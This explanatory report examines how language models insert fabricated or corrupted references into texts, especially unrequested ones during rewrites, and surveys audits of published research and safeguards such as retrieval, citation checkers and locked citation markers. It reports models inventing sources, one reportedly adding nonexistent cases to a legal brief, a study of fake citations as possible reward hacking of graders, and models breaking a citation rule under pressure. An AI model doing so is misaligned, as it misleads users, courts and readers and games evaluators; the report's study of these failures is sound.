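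Overall, 55% of the responses contained a fabricated reference. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35%, and only 32% of their responses were correct in every detail. The fabrication rate ranged from 98% for the small model Ministral 3B to 10% for Claude Opus 4.8, which declined 52% of the requests. When it answered, 21% of the references were fabricated. A benchmark that counted only correct references would give it no credit for declining.

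When a model identified a real paper and gave a working identifier, the journal and year were right more than 95% of the time, but the author list was right only 52% of the time. In the incorrect lists, the first author was usually right and the co-authors were invented. The accurate years are further evidence that the date errors in Niimi's study came from its template and not from a general weakness with dates, although a model that supplies a working identifier has probably memorised the reference unusually well.

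These rates may overstate how often models invent references in ordinary writing. Fifty of the 69 passages contained an invented reference when published, and for some of them there may be no suitable paper to cite. The models rarely reproduced those invented references, but generated different ones.

### Why a rewrite might gain references nobody asked for

The researchers asked for references in all these tests except the part of the audit that produced 3,030 citation-free responses. The audit's appendix shows that the researchers had told the models not to cite in that part, so those responses don't count against Bernstein's account.

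A model may add unrequested references because it is continuing a pattern in the draft. If an essay supports several claims with an author and a year in brackets, the same form becomes more likely after the next claim. The attention heads that copy text from the input could only repeat a reference already there, so to produce a new one, the model has to keep the form and fill in the names from its weights.

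The best evidence for this is that Huber and Niklaus observed Llama adding references to essays that already cited sources. Topaz and colleagues show that models can fill a gap in an existing text with a plausible invented reference, but the researchers marked the gap and asked for a reference. The revisions that Abdulhai and colleagues print are weak evidence against it, since none of them adds a source.

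Alternatively, the model may treat "improve" as a request for stronger evidence. Adding a source makes a claim look better supported, and a grader who doesn't check the source may prefer that version. In the trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, the chatbot cited Kahneman and Deaton although the participant's request contained no reference to imitate. However, that participant had asked for new text rather than a rewrite.

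In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested how strongly models respond to an explicit request for evidence by putting 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models. These included three base models and the versions that developers had trained further from each. Asking for at least two citations raised the estimated share of responses with a faulty citation from 34% to 74% in the further-trained models. In the base models, the estimated share fell from 9% to 1%, but these models seldom cited anything.

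Part of the increase probably comes from models giving more citations, since a response counted as faulty if even one citation was invented or unsupported. Length alone doesn't explain the increase, because asking for a longer answer without mentioning sources led to a rate of faulty responses 28 points lower than asking for citations did. Naboulsi built a simple grader that looked only at surface features of the citations, without checking whether the works existed. It ranked the further-trained models' responses higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

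This shows how training could reward invented references, but Naboulsi concludes that it doesn't prove training did so. The models may simply have been following the instruction to cite. Further training was also expected to increase fabrication most for obscure papers, where the incentive to guess is strongest, but the experiment found no such pattern. The prompts without an extra request for citations don't show what models do when no one asks for references, because the questions themselves were about finding particular works.

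The two explanations lead to different predictions. If models continue a pattern, new references should appear mainly in drafts that already have some, perhaps even when the user asks only for grammar corrections. If models treat "improve" as a request for evidence, references should also appear in drafts that have none, but rarely in grammar edits. Both explanations could be true at once, and both fit Bernstein's case, because his draft already cited cases, he asked for better writing, and his sentence about what federal courts consistently do needed support.

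Even the newest rates for requested references can't show how often a rewrite contains an invented one. That depends on two quantities:

$$\text{invented references per rewrite}=\text{references added per rewrite}\times\text{share of them that are invented}$$

No published study appears to have measured how many references current models add when a user asks only for a better essay, and the number of invented references depends on this. If a model added one reference in every 20 rewrites and 35% of them were invented, about one rewrite in 57 would contain an invented reference. If it added two to every rewrite, there would be an average of 0.7 invented references per rewrite. The 35% might not apply either, because a model that wasn't asked for references doesn't have to add one where no famous paper fits.

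## Invented references in published research

Authors can catch a model's invented references before publishing, so laboratory tests don't show how many reach published papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest count, from a check of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. Most of the papers came from three servers where researchers post work before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). The rest were a random tenth of recent articles in PubMed Central, an archive of peer-reviewed journals.

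### Counting only the excess

The audit checked whether each cited title exists. Software first searched for the titles in an index built from two large scholarly databases, which left 4.9% of the references unmatched. Many of these were to non-academic sources or had titles that the software had extracted badly. GPT-4o-mini removed the references that were probably not academic works, which cut the unmatched share to 2.33%. It then cleaned up the remaining titles for a second search, which cut it to 1.54%. Finally, Zhao and colleagues looked up the remaining references in Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found a clear match or several papers citing the same title.

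A reference that fails all these steps may still be real. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the citations it checked in AI survey papers could not be traced. The revised version withdrew that figure because the software had misread references in PDF files, and the resulting errors looked just like invented citations.

Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem by not treating every unmatched reference as invented. The unmatched rate was fairly stable until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so they use that earlier rate as a baseline for ordinary errors and count only what exceeds it. They estimate the excess with a regression, but the idea is a subtraction:

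$$\text{invented references}\approx N\times(u-b)$$

Here *N* is the number of references in a period, *u* is the share that is unmatched and *b* is the baseline share. Suppose papers posted in one month of 2021 contain a million references and 5,000 are unmatched, so the baseline is 0.5%. In a month of 2025, 18,000 of two million references are unmatched, or 0.9%. At the baseline rate, ordinary errors would account for 10,000 of them. The other 8,000, or 0.4% of all references, count as invented, although nobody can tell which of the 18,000 they are.

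The subtraction works only if ordinary errors stay equally common. They might not, since the works cited in a 2021 paper have had years to enter the databases, while a 2025 paper may cite something a few months old. The Google Scholar search should reduce this problem, and Zhao and colleagues report consistent results from their sensitivity tests.

Other features of the method lower the estimate. It counts a real title with made-up authors as a match, and it can do the same with an invented title that several papers have already cited. Zhao and colleagues therefore consider their figures very likely to be a lower bound. That is plausible, but it assumes that the baseline hasn't drifted.

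### A few references in many papers

The table gives the estimates for August 2025 and the increase since 2020 in the share of papers with a few or many unmatched references.

| Source of papers | Excess rate | Invented references that month | Papers with up to 10% unmatched | Papers with at least 50% unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | +3.6 points | +0.1 points |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 | +1.5 points | +0.2 points |
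| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 | +7.4 points | +2.0 points |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 | +1.4 points | +0.02 points |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trends continued to the end of the year. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they extrapolated from a tenth of the papers, so the last few digits of the estimate are unreliable.

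Most affected papers have a small share of unmatched references, so a few wholly fabricated papers cannot account for the problem. SSRN fits this pattern least well, because papers whose references are mostly unmatched also became noticeably more common there.

Invented references were more common in papers by small teams and by authors with few earlier publications. The real researchers named in them had published 69% more than those named in comparable real references. This fits the experiment in which Claude declined to name a paper by a little-known researcher but named the wrong paper for a famous one.

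### A second audit of biomedical papers

Maxim Topaz's team at Columbia University, which also ran the laboratory test of 26 models that gave the newest fabrication rates, audited about 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central. The audit found 4,046 invented references, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two.

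Both audits found a sharp rise from mid-2024, but their estimates of its size differ widely. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each, so an excess of 0.27% means roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. The other audit found 51 per 10,000 papers in late 2025, according to Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University.

Much of this gap probably arises because the second audit checked only references with a PubMed identifier, about 97 million of 126 million, and an invented work is less likely to have one. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, an analysis by journalists at *Nature* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), also suggests that the audit missed many invented references. The journalists used software to screen about 4,000 publications from five large publishers, then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. Of these, 65 contained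 a reference to a work that did not seem to exist, 22 had only genuine references and 13 were unclear. The 65 publications are 1.6% of the sample, seven times the rate that Topaz's team found for 2025, even though the journalists checked only 100 by hand.

None of this confirms the figure of 1,400. It comes from a statistical excess, whereas the other two analyses tried to identify particular references.

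### Papers at computer science conferences

Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, compared the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four conferences on high-performance computing. They looked for cited titles that did not exist at the cited location, ignoring small errors such as typos. They found none in 2021 and 38 in 2025, in 13 of 353 papers. Some were reworded titles of real papers, so those references were corrupted rather than invented. Errors in the method can't easily explain the increase, because the same method found nothing in 2021.

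Several checks of papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, have produced different results. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, scanned 4,841 papers and listed 100 faulty references from just over 50 of them, about 1% of the papers scanned. They work for GPTZero, which sells such scans, but Fortune (2026) reports that a GPTZero employee verified each flagged reference by hand. Some of the faults are hard to dispute. One reference credits a paper to "John Doe and Jane Smith", another to "Firstname Lastname and Others", and several have a row of Xs where the identifying number should be.

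*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) classified 66 of the 100 references as total fabrications. Of all 100, 29 had an identifier that belonged to something else, such as a working link to an unrelated paper. A reader checking a reference therefore has to compare the title as well as click the link.

Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) report a much higher rate in *Phantom References*. They estimate that about one in 20 papers at NeurIPS 2025 and at USENIX Security, a computer security conference, has at least two faulty references. They count real works with largely wrong author lists, which Zhao and colleagues do not, and they include likely failures as well as those a person has confirmed. Even so, they estimate that fewer than 1% of references are faulty at most of the conferences they studied. A paper may have dozens of references, so even a low rate per reference can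 affect many papers.

The conference that published CLEAR has also published papers with invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers appeared at EMNLP 2025.

Manual checks matter in all these studies. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined papers on computing education and confirmed only 30 of 464 suspicious references as invented. One of the 30 has a real title and the correct venue but all the wrong authors, so Zhao and colleagues' audit would have passed it.

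### Whether editing put them there

A few false references in an otherwise sound paper are to be expected if the author wrote it with some help from a chatbot. The chatbot might have added a source while polishing the text, as Bernstein says Copilot did to his brief. The author might also have asked it for relevant literature, or had it complete a half-finished bibliography. In all three cases, the false references look the same in the published paper.

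Zhao and colleagues link invented references to the use of models for writing. They estimated from the wording of abstracts how much authors in each arXiv subfield had used models, and found a correlation of 0.44 with the rate of invented references. Estimated use therefore accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields (0.44² ≈ 0.19). The same link appears in individual papers. Polishing an abstract with a chatbot can change its wording enough to affect the estimate, but a researcher who does this may also ask the chatbot for sources. The invented references may therefore come from those requests rather than from the editing.

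The timing counts against polishing as the main cause. The rate of unmatched references began to rise in 2023, when researchers were rapidly adopting models as writing assistants, but it rose most steeply from mid-2024. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects the arrival of AI search and of research agents that automatically collect citations from the web. If so, literature search introduces more invented references than polishing does.

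One weakness of their explanation is that a tool that looks up real works should invent fewer references. Another possible explanation is that authors began giving language models whole manuscripts, including reference lists, instead of single paragraphs. The audit tests neither explanation.

Completing a bibliography probably leads to a different kind of error. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models with web search the titles and first authors of 931 papers and asked for a full entry for each in BibTeX, a common format for reference lists. 50.9% of the entries were correct in every field. A model that has the title can copy it and get the other details wrong, which produces a corrupted reference. This could explain many of the wrong author lists at conferences, but it is less likely to explain the missing titles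 that Zhao and colleagues counted.

Researchers may copy some invented references from Google Scholar rather than get them directly from a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works there that exist only as entries in other papers' reference lists. Tay cites a survey of 97 researchers in which 41.5% said they copied BibTeX entries without checking them.

### What authors say happened

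Topaz gave the most direct testimony about editing in an interview reported by 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. He said that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. He studies AI and knew about invented references, so he checked all the citations. An editor at the journal still questioned one of them, and it turned out that the chatbot had added a work that didn't exist. If the chatbot added it during a later round of polishing, a check of the earlier version couldn't have caught it.

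Topaz's story is probably better evidence than Bernstein's, because Topaz volunteered it, whereas Bernstein had to explain himself to a judge who could punish him. But Topaz hasn't published his prompts either. In CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, he also explains that such errors arise when an author states a fact and asks AI for a citation, which leaves some doubt about whether he himself had asked only for polishing.

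Other explanations involve literature searches and translation tools. Naddaf and Quill describe a dental paper that cited a garbled version of a preprint by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac, who noticed because he didn't recognise his own work. A co-author of the dental paper said that the team had used ChatGPT to help find references and had verified them, but that this one, "originating from an LLM suggestion", got into the draft by accident. Springer Nature's head of research integrity told Naddaf and Quill that some authors had documented how a translation tool caused the problem. Those cases are closer to editing than to literature search, because translation regenerates the whole text, much as rewriting does.

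In a third case, 12 of the 14 references in a Springer Nature article did not exist. The author told Retraction Watch (2026) that the list had gone in by mistake and supplied two replacements, the first of which contained more nonexistent works.

All four conferences that Bienz and colleagues studied required authors to disclose their use of AI, but none of the papers disclosed using it to generate citations. One paper acknowledged AI only for grammatical edits, yet it contained a link with a tag showing that it came from ChatGPT. The linked work was real. Either the authors had used ChatGPT for more than they disclosed, or it had added a source while correcting their grammar, and it is impossible to tell which from the paper alone. Bienz and colleagues mention the case to show that disclosure is unreliable.

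### How publishers and conferences respond

Peer review doesn't reliably remove invented references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. This sample excludes manuscripts that journals rejected, including any rejected because of their references. Grounded AI, the company that supplied the software for the *Nature* analysis, says it flags about ten times as many problematic citations in submissions as in published papers. Journals may therefore stop many of the worst manuscripts but rarely correct individual references in the ones they accept.

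Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references, and that she doesn't let those authors resubmit. Springer Nature withdraws submissions when it finds such references, while Taylor & Francis and Sage may ask for a revision if the errors don't affect the conclusions.

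Publishers have done much less about papers already in print. When Topaz's team finished its audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers. Two former journal editors argued in a commentary on the audit that journals should retract any paper with an invented reference. Topaz told Retraction Watch that a correction may be more proportionate when one or two such references are incidental to the findings.

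The organisers of ICLR 2026, another large AI conference, had GPTZero screen the submissions. Its software checked more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000 for manual checking. Around 1,000 manuscripts contained at least one flagged citation. The organisers rejected the confirmed cases but wouldn't tell *Nature* how many there were. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), the organisers also reported a significant rate of false alarms.

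In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they hadn't checked a model's output. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* lists invented references among his examples of such evidence. After the ban, arXiv will accept an author's work only after a peer-reviewed venue has accepted it. Since October 2026, arXiv has also limited each person to two new submissions a month. Jones (2026) places this limit in a wider debate about low-quality papers written with AI in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?*.

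It is too early to tell whether these measures work. A November headline in Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past", but the audits and conference counts above cover nothing later than early 2026, and the most recent figures were still rising. *Testing Our Foundations* reports that confirmed cases at its main computing education conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

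The arXiv rule makes no exception for authors who asked a chatbot only to polish their text. Dietterich's announcement, as quoted by Research Information, holds each author responsible for a paper's contents "irrespective of how the contents were generated". Springer Nature is more lenient and corrects a paper instead of retracting it when its authors can document what went wrong and show that the rest is reliable. To qualify for a correction, a researcher whose chatbot added a reference during editing would need to have kept the earlier draft and the prompt.

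## What retrieval and citation checks prevent

Bans and corrections come after an author has submitted a false reference. Before submission, software can give the model real sources to use when it rewrites a draft, or look up the references in the rewritten version. Both methods can greatly reduce the number of invented references, but neither stops a model from adding a source when the author only wanted better prose.

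### Retrieval for an essay, step by step

Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, describe a retrieval system that answers questions about scientific literature. It starts from a question, so a version for essays needs an extra step at the beginning to decide what to search for. For the student's paragraph about safer roads, the process could work like this:

1. The model lists the claims that need support. Hale's article already covers tired and distracted drivers, and the line about the coat needs no source. That leaves the claim that people could not trust a machine.
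2. The model turns this claim into a query, such as "survey public trust self-driving cars". OpenScholar also has the model generate keywords, because the paper search engine Semantic Scholar copes badly with long questions.
3. Software finds passages and ranks them. OpenScholar's collection contains 45 million open-access papers, cut into blocks of 250 words with an embedding for each. The software takes the 100 blocks whose embeddings are closest to the query's and adds results from Semantic Scholar and a web search. A second model, the reranker, then reads the query together with each passage and scores how relevant the passage is.
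4. Software puts the best passages into the model's input and numbers them. OpenScholar uses ten for questions that require several papers.
5. The model writes the new version and puts a passage's number after each claim that the passage supports. Software can replace the number with the authors, title and year from its records, so the model doesn't have to generate them.

Asai and colleagues summarise retrieval and writing as

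$$y,\mathbf C=\mathcal G\big(x,\ \mathcal R(x,\mathbf D)\big)$$

where *x* is the input, **D** the collection, 𝓡 the retriever, 𝓖 the model, *y* the new text and **C** its citations. For an essay, *x* would contain the request and the draft.

Every citation in **C** should point to a retrieved passage, but the formula doesn't limit the number of citations. In its last step, OpenScholar's model looks for claims that need a citation but lack one, and inserts one. That makes sense for a literature review, but a student who wanted smoother sentences would get references they never asked for.

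### Would retrieval have helped in CLEAR?

Huber and Niklaus suggest that the lack of retrieval could have caused Llama's invented references. Their experiment can't test this, because none of their models had retrieval.

The suggestion also doesn't explain why some essays gained invented references and others apparently didn't. Llama lacked retrieval for every essay, but the invented references that Huber and Niklaus describe appeared where the author had already cited sources.

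The lack of retrieval is a better explanation of why the added references didn't exist, since a model without retrieval has to fill in names and titles from its weights. Asai and colleagues had models answer research questions and list the papers they cited, then checked whether those papers existed. OpenScholar 8B is a version of Llama 3.1 8B with retrieval and further training.

| Model | Papers cited per computer science answer | Nonexistent | Papers cited per biomedical answer | Nonexistent |
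|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.20 | 92.1% | 5.58 | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.14 | 78.1% | 6.98 | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 5.74 | 78.7% | 5.24 | 94.8% |
| OpenScholar 8B | 9.65 | 0% | 6.25 | 0% |

The zeros are largely due to OpenScholar's design, since it cites numbered passages from papers already in its collection or search results. The other rates are much higher than those in later studies of newer models, such as Niimi's, which found that 17% of GPT-4.1's references were invented. Retrieval would therefore probably make a smaller difference today. The OpenScholar study has since appeared in *Nature*, and Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) describes newer systems that build on it, including one that searches in several steps.

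OpenScholar 8B also cited more papers per answer than Llama 3.1 8B did. Retrieval could likewise lead a model to add more references when it rewrites an essay, though a smaller share of them would be invented. Suppose a model without retrieval adds one reference in every five rewrites, and half of those references are invented. That makes ten invented references per 100 rewrites. If the same model with retrieval adds one reference to every rewrite and 2% are invented, the total falls to two. But the other 98 references would be to real works that the essay writers may never have read. If a tenth of those works don't support the sentences they are attached to, the essays would also contain about ten unsupported citations.

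### Real papers in the input, invented ones in the output

A model given real sources won't necessarily stick to them. In *Paper Pilot*, Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni (2026) gave two OpenAI models the details of four real papers and asked for a 600-word review of related work on six subtopics. None of the papers covered the last two subtopics, but the prompt required at least one citation for each. In one condition, the prompt also let the models cite any other literature from memory.

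In that condition, 34 of gpt-5.2's 135 citations (25.2%) were faulty. Seven had an identifier that doesn't exist, and 27 had a real identifier that belonged to a paper with a different author or year. Jha and colleagues count all 34 as fabricated, but some of the 27 could be real papers cited with the wrong identifier, which would make them corrupted references rather than fabricated ones. The older and weaker gpt-4o-mini produced no faulty citations, but only because it covered the two subtopics without citing anything, despite the requirement.

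In the other condition, the models could cite only the four papers and had to insert a visible placeholder where a subtopic had no support. Neither model produced a faulty citation, and they flagged 88 of the 90 unsupported subtopics. The four papers were in the input in both conditions, so the improvement came from the instructions. These banned outside sources and also gave the models an acceptable way to leave a gap, and the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

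These models were explicitly asked for citations while writing new text, so the 25.2% figure doesn't apply to requests for better prose. To test Huber and Niklaus's suggestion directly, researchers could give one model the same drafts with retrieval on and off, then count how many references it adds and how many of those don't exist.

### Real sources attached to the wrong claims

Retrieval can still lead to unsupported citations. Asai and colleagues measured this with two scores. Citation recall is the share of statements needing a source that have adequate support from their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their statement and are necessary. The F1 score combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

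$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

On the computer science questions, GPT-4o scored 0.1 out of 100 without retrieval, 31.1 with retrieved passages and 39.5 with the full OpenScholar process. Retrieval made a large difference to the same model, but many statements still lacked adequate support. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring is strict, because it judges each sentence separately even when a citation in the next sentence covers both. A score of 39.5 therefore doesn't mean that 60% of the citations were wrong.

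Ranking matters a great deal, since removing the reranker lowered the score with GPT-4o from 39.5 to 22.9. Supplying more passages doesn't make up for poor ranking, at least with small models. Llama 3.1 8B's answers and citations both got worse when it received more than ten passages.

In *CiteEval*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) had people correct the citations in 1,200 answers by four models from 2024, which were given ten retrieved passages for each answer. The annotators could delete a citation, keep it or add a better one. The paper's figures imply that they deleted about one in six of the models' citations, just over half of them for being misleading. About 3% of the statements came from the model's own weights, so even a model given relevant passages sometimes adds facts from elsewhere.

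Some citations support a claim but are still poor choices. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, an answer about inertia cites the script of a science fiction film, although a more credible source was available. The script would pass an automatic test of whether it supports the sentence, even though a physics teacher might reject it as a source.

### Wrong details after a search

A model with web search can also find the right paper but report its details incorrectly. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study of BibTeX entries, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash got 83.6% of the fields right. The table shows the percentage correct for eight of the nine fields. Little-cited papers are those in the bottom quarter by citations for their journal or conference. Recent papers are those from 2025 and 2026.

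| Field | All papers | Much-cited | Little-cited | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 91.1 | 97.3 | 90.4 | 79.8 |
| Year | 88.3 | 98.7 | 88.3 | 67.0 |
| Journal or conference | 87.6 | 97.4 | 88.0 | 67.0 |
| Volume | 83.3 | 89.8 | 82.5 | 57.2 |
| Title | 80.6 | 90.6 | 74.4 | 71.6 |
| Pages | 77.5 | 93.2 | 74.9 | 41.4 |
| DOI (permanent identifier) | 75.5 | 90.0 | 73.0 | 52.2 |
| Issue number | 72.0 | 74.1 | 71.5 | 59.3 |

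The figures for authors and titles need some care because the prompt already contained the title and the first author's name. Most title errors were small differences in form. The author figure covers only the first author's surname, and accuracy fell to 79.6% when all surnames had to match. As in other tests, the models were worse at co-authors.

Missing fields accounted for about three-fifths of the errors. An entry without an issue number is incomplete but won't mislead anyone. Only 1.8% of all fields were invented, and another 1% came from a different paper or the wrong version of the same paper. Search therefore seems to prevent most of the worst errors when the user names a real paper, though a student whose reference list has the wrong page numbers may still lose marks.

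Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models relied heavily on memory, because accuracy was 27.7 points lower for recent papers than for much-cited ones. They also write that models commonly found the right paper and then reconstructed its details from memory. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether a model had copied a field from a web page or generated it from its weights. New papers may also be harder to find, since databases take time to index them.

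Search quality also seems to matter. On recent papers, Gemini got 83.4% of the fields right, compared with 56.9% for GPT-5 and 54.7% for Claude, even though Gemini consulted a median of only eight sources per entry and GPT-5 consulted 50.

Sometimes the models didn't search at all. GPT-5 skipped the search for 12.2% of the much-cited papers. It wrote 49 entries without searching, all but one for much-cited papers, and 85.1% of the fields in them were correct, compared with 91.7% across all its entries for much-cited papers. The difference is based on few entries, but it gives no reason to think that GPT-5 skipped the search only when it could write the entry correctly without it. A request to polish a paragraph calls for a search less obviously than a request for a reference does, so the availability of search is weak evidence that a rewrite used it.

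### Fetching the official record

Rao and Callison-Burch also tested a way to correct the entries. Their tool, clibib, doesn't use a language model. It fetches a paper's record from a service that draws on publishers' and libraries' databases. In the two-stage version, the model first writes an entry as before. Software then fetches the record and checks that the titles are similar, and the model replaces its own details with those in the record.

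This raised the share of fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3% and damaged only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct. In a single-stage version, GPT-5 and Claude had to find the paper, call the tool and write the entry in one step. Their share of fully correct entries rose to about 70%, but they damaged 4.8% of the correct fields.

Rao and Callison-Burch credit the better result to separating the search from the revision. Another possible reason is that in the two-stage version, the software looked up each paper by the web address or DOI in the benchmark's own data, while in the single-stage version the model had to find an identifier itself. The two-stage result therefore shows what is possible when somebody already knows exactly which paper is meant, such as an author who has the article open on their screen. It doesn't show what happens when a chatbot has just suggested a title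 the author doesn't recognize.

The same service also supplied many of the answers used for marking, which could have inflated the gain. Rao and Callison-Burch found larger gains in the three research fields where they had also consulted a second database, which is somewhat reassuring. But in one of those fields, quantum computing, the second database contained fewer than a tenth of the papers.

### False references that a search can find

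A search can also return references that other people's chatbots invented. Retraction Watch reported that some recent biomedical papers cite works that don't exist. Suppose one such paper states that passengers trust self-driving cars more after a ride and cites "Morton and Reyes, 2019", which doesn't exist. If software retrieves that passage, the model may copy the invented citation into the student's essay.

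OpenScholar reduces this risk by citing the real paper that contains the passage. The student's claim would still be unsupported, however, because that paper has no real source for it. This may be one reason invented references in published papers kept increasing after AI search tools spread, but nobody has measured how many entered the literature this way.

Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac of a citation to his work after counting the garbled reference in the dental paper that Naddaf and Quill describe. A checker that matched titles as loosely would accept that reference as real. A stricter checker would catch it but would also flag more genuine references that contain typing errors.

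### Agents that check legal citations

AI agents can now do some of the reading needed to find unsupported citations. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson describe a test at Princeton on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. Most came from real federal appeals between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had chatbots, and the researchers planted errors in them. The best result they report came from GPT-5, used as an agent that could search legal databases and the web repeatedly before answering.

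| Planted error | Share that GPT-5 caught |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
| The citation leads to a different case | 97.1% |
| The case does not support the claim | 84.0% |
| The quotation is not word for word | 82.6% |
| The page number is wrong | 18.2% |

Overall, the agent caught 82.8% of the errors, nearly 20 percentage points more than GPT-5 did without searching. It also found more than ten mistakes by the original lawyers, such as a volume number of 216 that should have been 276. At these rates, it would very likely have caught both cases that Copilot reportedly added to David Bernstein's brief, and about 17 of the 21 false quotations in *Noland*.

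The agent did poorly on page numbers because free databases often leave out the official ones, so it had nothing to compare them with. Many court opinions are available only through paid services such as Westlaw and Lexis, and even those services lack some. Canada has a free database, CanLII, that covers most of its court opinions, but it didn't allow automated agents when Liu and colleagues wrote. An agent checking a student's essay would have the same problem with paywalled articles. It could confirm that Hale's article exists without being able to read it.

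Liu and colleagues report how many errors the agent caught, but not how often it flagged a correct citation. That could matter more in practice, because most citations are correct. If a brief has one false citation among 50 and the agent wrongly flags 4% of the others, a clerk will investigate about two false alarms for each real error. The agent also missed 16% of the cases that didn't support the claim, so a lawyer would still have a duty to read the cases after a clean result.

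### Three safeguards on one paragraph

Retrieval and checking both leave the model free to change the references. A third approach takes the references out of its hands. Suppose the student wants the paragraph about safer roads polished. Before the model sees it, software replaces the citation with a marker:

> Self-driving cars would make our roads safer. Most crashes happen because a driver was tired or distracted CITE-1, and a computer is never either. People say they could not trust a machine, but people only come to trust something after they have needed it.

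The model rewrites this version with an instruction to keep every marker. Software then compares the markers before and after. If any marker is missing, new or duplicated, the software rejects the rewrite. Otherwise, it puts "(Hale, 2017)" back. The model can't change 2017 to 2018, because it never generates the date.

Counting markers isn't enough, though, because the model could keep CITE-1 and also type "(Morton and Reyes, 2019)" as ordinary text. The software therefore has to look for citations outside the markers too. If *M* lists the markers in a text with the number of times each occurs, and *F* is the set of apparent citations outside them, the rule for a draft *s* and a rewrite *y* is

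$$\text{accept } y \iff M(y)=M(s)\ \text{ and }\ F(y)=\varnothing$$

Finding *F* is the harder part, because a phrase like "a survey by Morton and Reyes" is more difficult to detect than a year in brackets. Flagging every name and number that doesn't appear in the draft would catch more of these phrases but also raise more false alarms. This check is only an illustration and hasn't been tested.

The table shows how each safeguard would handle four changes to the student's paragraph.

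| Change in the rewrite | Retrieval before writing | Checking after writing | Locked references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds "Morton and Reyes, 2019", which does not exist | Less likely | Caught by a search for the title | Rejected if the software recognises it as a citation |
| Changes "Hale, 2017" to "Hale, 2018" | Less likely if the search finds Hale's article | Caught by comparison with the official record | Prevented |
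| Adds a real article that the student has not read | Possibly more likely | Passes if the article supports the claim | Rejected if the software recognises it as a citation |
| Moves Hale's citation to a claim about trust | Still possible | Caught only if the checker reads the article | Passes |

Checking citations after writing can also leave an unsupported claim in the essay. If the student learns that Morton and Reyes don't exist and deletes only the citation, the essay still states that passengers who have taken one ride are twice as willing to take another. The model that invented the reference also wrote that claim, so the student would have to delete the whole sentence. Comparing the essay with the original draft would show which sentences are new.

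The citation lock can't protect the meaning of a sentence. If the rewrite changes "most crashes" to "nearly all crashes" and keeps the marker, the software restores the correct reference, but the cited article may not support the new wording. The lock can also reject good edits, because cutting a repetitive sentence removes any marker in it, and the software can't determine whether the student would have approved the cut.

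Long texts would cause more rejections. If each marker had a 99% chance of surviving, all 30 markers in a paper would survive about 74% of the time (0.99^30 ≈ 0.74). Rewriting one paragraph at a time would help, because the software would repeat only the paragraphs that fail.

Of the three methods, locking best suits a student who only wants better prose, because the model then has no reason to change the sources. A student who wants stronger evidence needs retrieval, and can ask for it separately, read the sources it finds and then decide what to cite.

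### Rules in current writing systems

Some recent writing systems have rules for citations added during revision. Paper Pilot, for example, limits citations to papers that the user has supplied or approved. If a revision adds a citation, the system must audit the new material again, and the user must approve it. Paper Pilot enforces these rules through instructions to the model, not through separate software.

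Jha and colleagues tested how well models followed a shortened version of the instructions when pressed for citations. After the model had left placeholders for the unsupported subtopics, they told it in a follow-up message that the editor wouldn't accept them and wanted real citations. The weaker gpt-4o-mini then broke the rule for 26 of 36 subtopics and produced four faulty citations. The newer gpt-5.2 broke it for two of 24 and produced no faulty citations.

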